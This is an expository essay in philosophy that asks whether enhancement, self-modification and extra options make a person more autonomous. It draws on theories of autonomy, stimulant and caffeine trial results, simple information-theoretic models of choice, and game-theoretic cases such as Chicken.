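# Does becoming more powerful make a person freer? Self-modification, augmentation and autonomy

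## What is being judged: powers, options, desires and self-government

Augmentation is any change, by tool, drug, implant or edit, that increases what a person or other agent can do. Spectacles, coffee and pocket calculators all count, and so would a chip in the brain. Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change to its own abilities, habits or desires, and people have long done it by training, fasting and giving up drink. Some changes are both, but not all. Parents who select the genes of a future child augment someone else, while a monk who trains himself to want less modifies himself and may gain no new ability. For any such change, we can ask whether it makes the agent more autonomous, meaning better able to govern her life by her own values and reasons, and whether it brings her more of what she values.

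Doing what one wants is a fair first account of freedom, and someone who can do more can do more of what she wants. Yet many people fear that some powers would leave them, or their children, less free. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic enhancement because parents who programme a child's traits may commit the child to a life it never chose. *Autonomy and Enhancement* (Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) quotes this objection and argues against it, claiming that enhancement could increase autonomy itself. In *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002), the philosopher Peter Suber asks whether readers who could rewrite their own deep structure would trust themselves to do it. He remarks that even parents who are relaxed about drugs would probably stop their children from experimenting with brain surgery.

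### Power and self-government

Optimisation power is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes one ranks highly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on it. Take all the outcomes that could have happened, and count those that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it got. The smaller their share of the total, the more power the agent exerted:

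$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number ranked at least as high as the actual one}}$$

Suppose a job-hunter faces 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and gets one that only seven others match or beat. Each bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as hers, so eight in 1,024, or one in 128, makes 7 bits. If a better search tool gets her the single best job, she has exerted 10 bits.

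Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can work this out exactly for a real life. The answer also depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of rival formulas, includes a default in its set-up, which is the spread of outcomes expected if the agent does nothing or acts as it usually does. An heir who would have been rich anyway gets no credit for being rich when measured against that default.

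The bigger gap is that the formula takes the ranking as given. A smoker whose craving puts the next cigarette first gains bits from any gadget that fetches cigarettes faster, and gains just as many if an advertiser planted the craving. The formula therefore doesn't measure whether the ranking is the smoker's own, which is the question autonomy is about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) makes much the same distinction. Freedom concerns the ability to act without constraints and, on some views, with enough resources to make one's desires effective. Autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move someone to act. Having options is therefore a matter of freedom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) opens with the point that more self-government need not mean more options.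 For example, a novice who joins a silent order knowing what it involves is governing herself, even though she will have fewer options afterward.

Autonomy also comes in degrees and can vary across the parts of a person's life. Nearly every adult has basic autonomy, the minimal standing of someone who is responsible and can speak for herself. Perhaps nobody has ideal autonomy, which requires complete authenticity and no distorting influences. A person can also be autonomous in general yet unable to control one habit, as some addicted smokers are. Most augmentations will raise or lower a person's autonomy somewhat, or only in one part of life, rather than remove it entirely, which makes them harder to judge.

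### What makes a desire one's own

Most later writers start from Harry Frankfurt. His *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, such as the desire to drink, from second-order desires, which are about which desires to have or act on. He illustrates this with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him, so when he takes it anyway, he is overcome by a desire he disowns. The willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a philosophy department's teaching page, he would do whatever it took to get the craving back if it ever faded. The wanton addict has the craving but no view about it. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but philosophers widely read his view as an account of autonomy. On a strict version of that account, self-government depends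 only on whether a person is moved by the desires he wants to be moved by, so the willing addict governs himself however irresistible the drug.

A person's approval of their own desires is weak evidence of self-government if someone else can install that approval. A brainwasher who implants a desire could also implant approval of it. Appealing to a third-order desire to support the second-order one raises the same problem at the third level, and again at each level above.

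Historical accounts address this problem by looking at how a desire arose. John Christman's version, as Schaefer and colleagues summarise it, requires that a person assent to the process that produced her desires. A pupil indoctrinated so thoroughly that she cannot question any of her own attitudes may approve of everything she wants, but her teachers are governing her. It is hard to say which histories disqualify a desire. Every upbringing shapes a child who never agreed to it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that anyone can separate the good shaping from the bad without relying on the idea of autonomy that needs explaining.

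Other philosophers care less about where a desire came from than about what could change it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and Susan Wolf, hold versions of the view that a person governs herself only if her motives would respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. On this view, if jealousy made Othello unable to take in any evidence that Desdemona was faithful, he was not governing himself when he killed her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, argues that Othello made a terrible mistake but still governed himself. A milder version of the view requires only that people respond to their own reasoning, so that they notice what follows from what they already believe and want, and adjust. This version handles Othello's case better, since a person can reason competently from false beliefs.

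Relational accounts, which feminist philosophers did most to develop, connect autonomy to a person's relationships and social conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reproduces Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and, on the rare occasions when she forms interests of her own, counts them as less important than his. None of this troubles her, so she seems to pass Frankfurt's test, and many feminists count this against the test. Some relational theorists make the causal claim that people need the right relationships to develop the ability to govern themselves. Marina Oshana goes further and makes social conditions part of the definition of autonomy. On her account, autonomy requires actual power over the choices that set the direction of one's life, so a slave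 lacks it whatever the slave thinks or wants.

The stronger claim risks dismissing people who knowingly choose a constrained life. Uma Narayan describes women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and mobility, but they also name benefits, and Narayan refuses to treat them as dupes.

(There is also an incompatibilist account, on which nobody is autonomous if outside causes determine every choice. True or not, that verdict falls equally on people with implants and people without, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to get one.)

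### Feeling in control

None of these accounts treats self-government as a feeling, and experimental evidence supports this choice. The sense of agency, which is the feeling of being the author of an action, can be mistaken. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square on a screen, using one key to turn the dot left and another to turn it right. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and the longer delays made steering clumsy. In half of each student's 60 trials, the program also ignored any key press that would have turned the dot further off course when it was already heading within 90 degrees of the square. Nobody told the students about this help. After each trial they rated, from 1 to 9, how far the dot was under their control.

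At the two longer delays, participants reported more control when the program was discarding some of their commands. At the 100-millisecond delay, this help changed neither their ratings of control nor their speed, so their sense of control seems to have risen with their success.

The study of seventeen students and a dot would be weak evidence on its own. But *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on how people interact with machines, reports that ratings of agency track performance even when people know that outside factors produced most of it. Help can still affect the feeling of agency, though. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, another review, describes an experiment in which Coyle and colleagues gave people varying amounts of help in aiming a mouse at a target. They measured agency indirectly, using the fact that people who feel they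 caused an effect tend to judge the gap between action and effect to be shorter than it was. This shortening persisted with mild help but dropped sharply with medium and strong help. In this experiment people knew that the amount of help varied, which may explain part of the difference.

Counted in bits, the Tokyo students did have more control with the program's help, because they wanted the dot in the square and it got there sooner. But some of their own commands had stopped mattering, and a person may want to steer her life, not just believe that she does. Yudkowsky defends this preference in *Free to Optimize*.

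A person can have the capacity for self-government without exercising it. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings of "autonomy" in use: the capacity to govern oneself, actually doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights over oneself. Drugs and implants mostly act on capacities. If someone's memory doubles but she still leaves every decision to her brother, she has gained a capacity but governs herself no more than before. *Autonomy and the limits of cognitive enhancement* (Lewis, 2021) uses this distinction to qualify the claim by Schaefer and colleagues that better cognition brings more autonomy.

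### Depth and precision

Suber also distinguishes shallow from deep self-modification. A shallow change, such as taking caffeine or ginkgo, leaves the basic structure of a mind as it was, while a deep one alters that structure. A person would need a deep change to see at a glance that a table holds two hundred objects, to switch off her hearing as easily as she closes her eyes, or to believe anything as soon as she wished to. Suber declines to say whether education is deep or shallow, which seems wise, since some habits become so ingrained that no later schooling will change them.

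"Crude" and "precise" describe the tool. Brain surgery is crude, while a program that edits its own code makes exactly the change it writes. Precision is independent of depth. A surgeon can make a slight change, and a programmer can correct a label or rewrite the whole system. Humans have always had crude tools for deep change, but precise ones are new, and programmable machines are the first things they work on. This is why Suber's essay concerns imagined machines that count as persons.

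A precise tool is of little use without knowing where to apply it, and Suber expects that knowledge to lag behind the tools. A machine could probably work out how to enlarge its own memory, but making its jokes funnier would take trial and error on its own mind. One misplaced parenthesis might do as much damage as a slipped scalpel. The damage could be instant, and it could disable the faculties the machine would need to notice or repair it.

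### Four cases and eight questions

Four cases illustrate these distinctions. A calculator lets a person work out more and, at least at first, leaves her mind unchanged. A savings account locked until a set date is a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person removes or penalises some of her own future options. People open such accounts because they do not trust their later selves with the money. An implant that enlarges working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about, would be a deep change and, with present surgery, a crude one. An edit that removes a craving would also be deep, and it would be precise if its owner were a mind that could rewrite its own code. The edit would change what its owner wants without adding any skill, though somebody rid of a craving can often do much that she could not do before.

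Anyone judging such a change can ask eight questions about it. It makes sense to start with abilities and options and leave altered desires until late, because changing a person's desires also changes the standard by which that person will judge the result.

1. Does the person reason better?
2. Does she have more options, and is she better off for having them?
3. If the change takes options away, did she bind herself, and for reasons of her own?
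4. When the help is strong, does the outcome still depend on what she chooses?
5. What becomes of her own skill and judgement once something outside her head does the work?
6. Does the change alter what she wants?
7. Can she undo it, and will she still want to?
8. Does the new power miss its target, or destroy goods that depended on effort, on limits or on rivals not having the same power?

The answers can differ because autonomy is probably not a single quantity. Marway (2024), in *How Progressive are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy?*, discusses theories that measure autonomy along several dimensions, each a matter of degree. The locked account is designed to restrict the saver's options, but it can still pass Frankfurt's test because it protects the desire that the saver wants to act on. The memory implant could improve its owner's reasoning but leave her as deferential as the wife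 in Hill's example.

The craving edit is the hardest of the four to judge. An unwilling addict who chooses it removes a craving he had disowned. A willing addict could use the same technique to make the craving permanent, and Suber argues that the power to edit desires serves whichever desire is stronger. If a clinic performed the edit on the unwilling addict without asking him, his desires would end up in the same harmony as if he had chosen it, and Frankfurt's test would not distinguish the two operations.

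## Whether better reasoning makes a person freer

Philosophers who disagree about what autonomy is mostly agree that a person must be able to reason in order to have it. Schaefer and colleagues build their case for enhancement on that agreement. They leave open which account of autonomy is right, look for an ingredient that the leading accounts share, and argue that anyone who improves this ingredient improves autonomy on all of them. Their argument has five steps:

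1. On most accounts, people need the ability to reason in order to govern themselves.
2. On those accounts, better reasoning generally brings more autonomy, and worse reasoning brings less.
3. Some cognitive enhancements improve the relevant kinds of reasoning.
4. Those enhancements therefore generally make people more autonomous.
5. Autonomy is valuable, so there is a reason to develop and use them.

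Reasoning here means drawing valid conclusions, understanding the facts, and examining arguments critically, including one's own. Doing difficult sums or remembering obscure words matters much less. Even Frankfurt's theory, which is about desires, requires reasoning in this sense. The unwilling addict has to notice that his craving conflicts with his wish to quit, and then work out how to quit. False beliefs also interfere with choice. Someone who loves sunshine and moves to England because she thinks it is sunny has not really chosen England as the best place for her.

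Standard examples of reduced autonomy provide evidence that doesn't depend on this comparison of theories. They include brainwashing, manipulation, deception and lack of self-awareness, all of which interfere with how a person thinks.

Better reasoning doesn't always make a person freer. A woman who can see twelve considerations for and against every job may never accept one. Schaefer and colleagues grant this, and allow that some abilities may have an ideal level, above which they reduce autonomy. They doubt that many people are past that level, since hardly anyone would say that reducing people's reasoning ability would make them more autonomous. They add that knowing when to stop deliberating is part of reasoning well.

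Better reasoning could also lead a person further into error, since someone who starts from false beliefs may build a more elaborate system out of them. Schaefer and colleagues reply that the same objection would apply to education. This is only partly convincing, because schools, unlike a pill, teach facts as well as giving practice in thinking.

Some evidence suggests that more intelligent people are less easily influenced by others. Solomon Asch showed in 1951 that people will give obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines when everyone around them does, and several later studies found that more intelligent people conformed less. But these findings are correlations, since nobody raised anyone's intelligence to see whether conformity fell. Schaefer and colleagues knew of no similar studies on deception.

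Schaefer and colleagues' argument implies that more intelligent people are, other things being equal, more autonomous. They deny that this entitles intelligent people to run everyone else's lives, because the remedy they propose for low autonomy is to raise it, as schools do, rather than to take people's decisions away from them.

### How much reasoning is enough

Johannes Pömsl's Munich medical thesis, *Autonomie und neue biomedizinische Technologien* (2021), reprints an article in which he and Orsolya Friedrich dispute the inference from better reasoning to more autonomy. They start from the legal test of whether a patient may decide about her own treatment. She must be able to understand and remember the information, weigh it, reach a decision and communicate it. Anyone who can do these things passes, and being better at them, as a professor of logic might be, makes no difference. They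 suggest that extra intelligence above this threshold may go unused. Enhancement could in theory help people below it, but they expect it to help very few. The clearest cases are people in a coma or with dementia or severe intellectual disability, and they argue that stimulants such as methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) would not raise these people above the threshold.

Schaefer and colleagues had anticipated the threshold view. If clearing the threshold were all that mattered, a swindler who deceived a competent adult would not reduce her autonomy, which seems wrong. A threshold suits a court, which has to decide yes or no, but it fits autonomy less well because autonomy comes in degrees.

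Pömsl and Friedrich are more persuasive about what holds people back once they can reason adequately. The unwilling addict may understand his addiction perfectly and still take the drug. Many intelligent people can explain why they keep choosing unsuitable partners, but still choose them. Such people may need self-control or emotional insight, which more logic won't supply. Pömsl and Friedrich accept that reasoning still has some effect above the threshold, but think other things matter more there. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Schaefer and colleagues claim only that reasoning contributes to autonomy. It can do so and still make little difference when something else is missing.

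Pömsl and Friedrich also object to the search for a common ingredient in theories of autonomy, calling it "philosophical isolationism". Each theory requires things other than reasoning, and an enhancement may leave those unchanged or make them worse.

Lewis distinguishes between having the capacity for autonomy, exercising it and achieving it, and argues that direct cognitive interventions can improve only some dimensions of autonomy. A woman might think clearly and decide for herself to leave the country, but be unable to go because her husband has locked up her passport. She has the capacity for autonomy and has exercised it, but she hasn't achieved it because she can't act on her decision, and a better memory wouldn't change that.

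### Enhancing a child before birth

Habermas has a further objection to parents choosing a child's genes. A girl whose parents push her towards the piano can argue, sulk or quit, but she can't argue with a genetic edit they made before she was born. Habermas thinks this matters because people become the authors of their own lives partly by answering back to those who raise them. He makes an exception for preventing grave illness, since parents can reasonably presume the child would agree.

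Schaefer and colleagues want to extend that exception to better reasoning. They find it implausible that a child would prefer a less autonomous life, so they think parents could presume the child's consent. Parents already send young children to school without asking them, and a child has no say in a decision not to edit either.

Pömsl and Friedrich reply that this misreads Habermas. He is troubled by one person designing another, and they argue that the child's later consent can't remove the inequality between designer and child. That may be a good reason for parents not to design their children, but it doesn't show that the grown child governs her life any less well.

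The bioethicist Dena Davis worries about parents' expectations. Parents who have paid for a cleverer child may have a particular career in mind, and may be slow to accept any other. Schaefer and colleagues think a child who reasons well will be better at resisting such pressure, though they concede that an extremely controlling parent will probably find a way to control the child anyway.

### What existing drugs do for healthy adults

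All this assumes that the enhancement works. The philosopher Carmela Epright and a co-author imagine a drug, Epistemidol, that raises a woman's IQ and makes her keener to seek out information. The drugs that healthy students and employees take are less impressive. The best known are methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil.

The benefits are inconsistent in laboratory tests. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but no significant effect on attention or executive function, which includes abilities such as planning and self-control. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports no effect on any cognitive function across a wide range of doses, although the drug made people feel better. Some participants scored at or near the maximum on the attention tests, which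 left them little room to improve.

A better test score matters little unless it carries over to real work. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports a trial in which 75 healthy students studied four short texts for 35 minutes and took an exam on them a day later. Students who took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying averaged 6.6 out of 10, those who took it before the exam averaged 7.0, and those who took a placebo on both days averaged 6.4. The differences were not statistically significant, and group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation in grades. Sambeth and colleagues conclude that the drug doesn't help, and their Bayesian analysis also favoured no effect. Still, the gap between 7.0 and 6.4 is about 0.4 standard deviations, and groups of 25 are too small to distinguish a gap of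 that size from chance, so the trial is weaker evidence against a modest benefit than against a large one.

In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested a harder kind of thinking with the knapsack problem, in which a person tries to pick the most valuable combination of items that stays under a weight limit. In a double-blind design, forty adults aged 18 to 35 took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo, one per visit, over four visits at least a week apart. At each visit they attempted eight puzzles twice.

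People worked harder when they took the drugs. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. They also made about six more moves per attempt (putting an item into the bag or taking one out) with methylphenidate, and about seven more with dextroamphetamine. The increases for modafinil were not significant. But they still found the best answer only about half the time, with no significant difference between the drugs and the placebo, and the total value they packed was slightly lower with the drugs.

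Participants gained less value per move on all three drugs than on the placebo. The drop was about as large as if the puzzles had been 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. Their first full bag also had less in common with the best one, which Bowman and colleagues take as a sign of less systematic searching. People who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. These were single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe, so smaller or regular doses might work differently.

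Brain scans suggest an explanation. In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) used scans from a study of 11,875 children. They checked the results in five healthy adults, whom they scanned for about three hours each in a trial of 40 mg of methylphenidate. Stimulants were associated with changes in the brain's arousal and reward systems, but not in its attention networks. Kay and colleagues infer that the drugs make people more alert and a task seem more worth doing, without improving their ability to pay attention. Five adults is a very small sample, but the explanation fits the knapsack results well.

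The evidence for caffeine is more encouraging. *Acute caffeine intervention and cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of 14 studies of people aged 20 and under, found an overall effect of 0.41 standard deviations. The effect was 0.55 for attention, 0.34 for executive function and only 0.21 for accuracy. These gains would be useful to a tired student but fall far short of Epistemidol's effects.

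The argument for enhancing autonomy requires something that improves reasoning, but today's stimulants seem mainly to increase effort and alertness in healthy adults. This counts against the drugs more than the argument, because a future drug or implant might do better and people can already get help with reasoning from external tools.

### Drugs that reduce impulsivity

A drug might make a person more autonomous without making her cleverer. Consider a man with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who resigns during a meeting and soon regrets it. He could have seen that resigning was a mistake if he had stopped to think. Doctors already prescribe methylphenidate for ADHD, partly to reduce such impulsivity. If impulsivity undermines self-government, those prescriptions already enhance autonomy in some patients. This argument also avoids Pömsl and Friedrich's objection, because it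 concerns people who lack self-control rather than logic.

*Selective enhancement of cost sensitivity by methylphenidate in adult ADHD* gives it some support. In this placebo-controlled trial, 61 adults with ADHD decided whether to accept or reject options whose costs and benefits they had learned, once on the drug and once off it. Methylphenidate made them more sensitive to costs, which is roughly the effect one would want for the man in the meeting. *The ethics of Wegovy* extends the reasoning to a weight-loss drug that reduces "food noise", or persistent thoughts about food and hunger. The argument is that having fewer such thoughts makes it easier for children to act on the desires they want to act on.

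According to *Ritual to relief*, however, young people do not find that ADHD medication reliably improves their sense of control, and it often harms their self-esteem. The finding about control doesn't refute the argument, because a sense of control is poor evidence of actual control, as the students steering a dot showed. The harm to self-esteem is harder to dismiss, since someone who thinks less of herself may also trust her own judgement less.

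Healthy people also cannot assume that the drug would restrain their impulses. *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias* describes an experiment on 100 healthy people that measured how much cues linked to reward or punishment swayed their actions. Methylphenidate strengthened the cues' influence in people with a large working memory. The drug may therefore make some people easier to tempt, even if it may help others act on their reasons.

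### When only one option is best

In *Playing to lose* (2021), an essay for Oxford University Press, Susan Levin accuses advocates of radical enhancement of inconsistency. She says they promise that everyone will be free to enhance or not when critics bring up eugenics, but present enhancement as the only rational course when they argue for it. She criticizes, for example, a principle defended by Savulescu and Kahane that parents ought to aim for the child who can expect the best life. Savulescu and Kahane don't want the law to enforce this principle, but parents who accept it no longer think they can legitimately decline an enhancement that would give their child a better life.

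A similar worry applies to the enhanced person herself. If she reasons so well that she always sees the best option and takes it, she can seem to have no choice left.

Susan Wolf gave an influential reason to resist this conclusion in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) and *Freedom Within Reason* (1990). In her example, two equally strong swimmers on different beaches each see a child drowning and swim straight out to save it. The first swimmer could have walked away, but the second could not, because she understood too well why the child needed her. It would be odd to admire the second swimmer less or to call her rescue less free.

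Wolf thinks wrongdoing is different. Her example is JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up admiring his father and later has people tortured on a whim. JoJo is content with the desires that move him, so he passes Frankfurt's test. But Wolf argues that he is not responsible for his cruelty, because his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with it. On her asymmetric view, someone who can't help doing the right thing for the right reasons is free and deserves praise, but someone who can't help doing wrong is neither free nor blameworthy.

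Fischer and Ravizza reject the asymmetry. They argue that a man who does wrong for his own reasons is to blame even if, unknown to him, someone would have forced him to do it had he wavered. Wolf's view also requires a fact about which course is right, and some philosophers deny that there is one. If Wolf is right, though, counting lost options is a bad way to judge an enhancement. A person would lose an option through an edit that made her unable to overlook someone else's pain, or through one that made her unable to notice it, but only the second would make her less free.

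In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a holy will, such as God's, which by its nature wills only what the moral law requires. Nobody needs to tell such a being what it ought to do, because it has no contrary desires to overcome. Kant did not think this made it less free. He later refused to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the moral law, and he treated the ability to choose against it as a kind of incapacity. He thought human beings could approach holiness but never reach it.

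Kant would not necessarily have welcomed a pill for good behaviour. *Beyond attention* (Kappes, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) reports that methylphenidate reduced dishonesty in healthy adults. If those adults told the truth only because lying seemed more trouble than it was worth, they were no nearer to a holy will, since for Kant the reason for their honesty matters. Much of life also involves no moral question. *Kantian challenges for the bioenhancement of moral autonomy* points out that Kant accepted this, so people can exercise personal autonomy without exercising moral autonomy.

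An invented example shows what better reasoning does to an ordinary choice. A woman is choosing between two flats, one near the sea and one near her sister. One of them suits her values better, by 0.2 on some scale, and a stranger would think it equally likely to be either. Her chance of picking the better one is

$$P(\text{better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2b}}$$

where *b* stands for how reliably her choices follow her values. At *b* = 0 she might as well toss a coin. As *b* grows, she makes fewer mistakes.

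Mutual information is a measure, in bits, of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Here it measures how much her choice reveals about which flat she really favours. It would take one full bit to settle that question, and the formula subtracts the doubt that remains after she has chosen. With *p* for the chance that she picks the better flat:

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

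| Reliability (*b*) | Chance of picking the better flat | What her choice reveals about her values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 5 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 10 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 20 | 98% | 0.87 bits |

At *b* = 1 her choice is almost pure noise. At *b* = 20 her sister, who knows what she cares about, can predict it 98% of the time. A stranger who knows nothing about her can still do no better than 50%, however large *b* gets. Her choice has become predictable only to people who know her values, because her values now decide it. This is why it makes sense to say that it has become more her own. (The knapsack results suggest that stimulants could lower *b* for someone who already chooses well.)

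Mutual information can't establish autonomy by itself. Like Yudkowsky's measure of power, it doesn't depend on where the woman's values came from. The figure would still be 0.87 bits if she picked the *worse* flat just as reliably, because an observer who knew about this habit could infer which flat she favoured. A high score indicates autonomy only if she also makes the right choices and her values are really her own.

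Most philosophers in this debate could accept the move from 55% to 98%, though many would add conditions. Frankfurt would ask whether she wants to be moved by the desires that now move her so reliably. He even thought that some of the things people can't bring themselves to do help make them who they are. Philosophers who ask only that people respond to their own reasoning should find the move easiest to accept, because *b* more or less measures that responsiveness. Christman would want to know how she came by her values, and Wolf whether she can tell what is worth valuing. Oshana would ask whether she has the power to move into the flat she chose. Kant wouldn't count reliably satisfying a preference as autonomy of the will, which he thought requires following the moral law.

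Libertarians about free will have the most reason to object, because they hold that people sometimes make free choices that nothing before them determined. If freedom requires that a person could have chosen otherwise with her values and reasoning exactly as they were, a perfect reasoner doesn't have it when one option is clearly best. But a low *b* doesn't help libertarians either, because when the woman picks the wrong flat, as she does 45% of the time at *b* = 1, she does so by mistake. Robert Kane, a leading libertarian, looks for freedom in choices where a person has strong reasons on both sides and makes one set of reasons prevail by choosing. He also allows that someone can act freely from a settled character if earlier choices of this kind helped to form it.

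Even a perfect reasoner would face some open choices. If the two flats suit the woman equally well, the difference in value is zero and the formula gives 50% for every *b*. Joseph Raz argued that many important options can't be ranked at all. A career as a lawyer may be neither better nor worse than one as a clarinettist, nor exactly as good, and then no one could work out which to take by reasoning.

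## Whether more options leave a person better off

Suppose a letting agency offers a third flat to the woman choosing between two. She can take it if she prefers it, or rent the flat she would have rented anyway. It is hard to see how the offer could hurt her, and under certain assumptions it can't.

Write *A* for the set of options she already has, *u(a)* for how good option *a* would be for her, and *x* for the new option. If she always picks the best option available, then with *x* added she gets

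$$\max_{a \in A \cup \{x\}} u(a) = \max\left(\max_{a \in A} u(a),\; u(x)\right) \ge \max_{a \in A} u(a)$$

A new option *x* can't leave a person worse off if she always chooses the best option available. She gains if *x* beats everything she had, and otherwise she ignores it and loses nothing. This also holds when she is unsure how things will turn out, provided that *u(a)* is the value she can expect from option *a* given what she knows.

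The proof assumes that she picks correctly, that picking does not itself make her worse off, and that adding *x* does not change *u(a)*. The third assumption is the easiest to overlook. It fails whenever the new option changes how other people treat her or how she feels about the options she already had.

In his 1982 essay "Is More Choice Better than Less?", the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued against the idea that more choice is always better. Stanners (2017), in *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension*, sorts Dworkin's examples into seven kinds of harm. Each kind violates at least one of the three assumptions or falls on people other than the chooser.

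### Effort, mistakes and temptation

Choosing takes work. Yudkowsky, in *Harmful Options*, says anyone could write an unbeatable chess program in one line if its only legal move were the winning one. Each additional legal move gives the program something else to evaluate. Similarly, to take one of Dworkin's examples, a shopper comparing ten kinds of shirt has more to compare when the shop adds ninety more. She can limit the work by stopping early. Yudkowsky says he orders dessert quickly and then puts the menu away so he doesn't see the rest.

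Mistakes can do more harm than the effort of choosing. In the flat example, *b* stood for how reliably the woman's choices follow her values, and one flat suited her better by 0.2. With three flats, the same formula makes her chance of choosing each one proportional to *e* raised to *b* times its value. Suppose the worse of the first two flats has a value of zero and the new one is damp and scores 0.5 below it. At *b* = 1 she rents the damp flat 21% of the time, and her average result falls from 0.11 to −0.02. At *b* = 20 she rents it less than once in a million times and loses practically nothing, so bad options are much safer for someone who reasons well. In this model, a new option lowers her average exactly when it is worse than the average she was already getting.

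Temptation differs from random error because it pushes the same way every time. Dworkin gives the example of a guest who asks her friends to limit her drinking at a party because she knows what she will want by midnight. Refusing a temptation may also leave a person worse off. Yudkowsky recalls an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests, though psychologists have since had trouble repeating results of this kind.

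He also argues that an option can do harm even if nobody takes it or seriously considers it. He imagines a computer game in which a corridor runs alongside every hard level, bypassing all the enemies and giving the player everything she would have earned the hard way. She never uses it, because she knows it would cheat her of the experience she paid for. But she can always see it, and whenever she shoots an alien she knows that she didn't have to. Yudkowsky suspects that this would make the game less fun. If so, *u(a)* has fallen for the hard route although the route itself is the same. He pictures a Devil who makes someone miserable in this way, just by offering wishes that the victim always refuses.

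One reader of the essay plays *Skyrim* on a hard setting and is tempted to lower the difficulty after every tough battle, but still finds the game more satisfying on that setting. Another complained that the ventilation shafts in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* let players avoid almost every obstacle. These are anecdotes, but the first suggests that a visible shortcut can spoil some of the pleasure of a game while leaving most of it.

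Something similar may happen with gifts. Richard Titmuss, whom Dworkin cites, argued that giving blood altruistically becomes harder once people can sell it. The donor can still give, but she now has to turn down money, and she knows that a hospital could buy the blood elsewhere. Stanners replies that altruism requires only that she give selflessly, which she still can. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Titmuss, because the donor may care whether anyone needs her gift.

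Yudkowsky asks whether a being wise enough to foresee people's mistakes would be kind to offer them choices they were certain to get wrong, and he leaves the question open. He does not recommend that governments ban temptations. When a reader asked whom people should trust to remove their choices, he answered that those who can't trust their choices may not be able to trust their judgement about when to trust them, either.

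### When other people respond

A night cashier in a convenience store is better off if he can't open the safe. If he could, he would sensibly open it for anyone who held a gun to his head, and robbers would come because they expected him to. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point about negotiation. If a union's members refuse to let their leader accept a pay cut, management may settle for less than it would have demanded from a leader who could accept one.

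The game of Chicken shows how this works. Abdullah and Benjamin drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the table, which uses invented payoffs, Abdullah's comes first:

| | Benjamin swerves | Benjamin goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Abdullah swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Abdullah goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither driver can do better by changing only his own. This game has three equilibria. In the first, Abdullah goes straight and Benjamin swerves, and in the second, they do the reverse. In the third, each goes straight at random one time in ten, which gives each an average payoff of −0.1. If all three are equally likely, Abdullah's expected payoff is about −0.03.

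A friend called Petra removes Abdullah's steering wheel, so he can no longer swerve and the top row is deleted. Benjamin can swerve and get −1 or go straight and get −10, so he swerves, and Abdullah gets 1 because he has lost an option. This works only if Benjamin knows that Abdullah's wheel is gone, and the two crash if somebody has removed Benjamin's wheel as well.

*How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?*, the blog post that introduced Abdullah, Benjamin and Petra, simulates how common such cases are. Its author generated small games with random payoffs, averaged each player's payoff over all the equilibria, then deleted one of Abdullah's options and averaged again. Losing an option usually helped Abdullah less than a third of the time, but helped Benjamin about half the time. Abdullah gained most often when both players had many options, and Benjamin gained most often when he had many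 himself. The author infers that powerful people have an incentive to favour paternalism towards weaker ones.

These figures show how often a player gained, but not how much. Every game in the simulation gave each player at least three options, so Chicken, which has two, was not included. A reader also objected that the results depend heavily on the mix of games, and real conflicts are not random. Still, the simulation supports a modest presumption in favour of keeping one's options, with Chicken as an exception.

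A new option can also leave a person worse off if other people get it too. According to *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012), John Rawls thought that people choosing principles for their society would want the widest equal liberty, because nobody has to use a liberty she doesn't want. Dworkin answered that everyone else gets the same liberty and may use it. A woman who never wants to pollute a river still has reason to object to a liberty that lets her neighbours pollute it.

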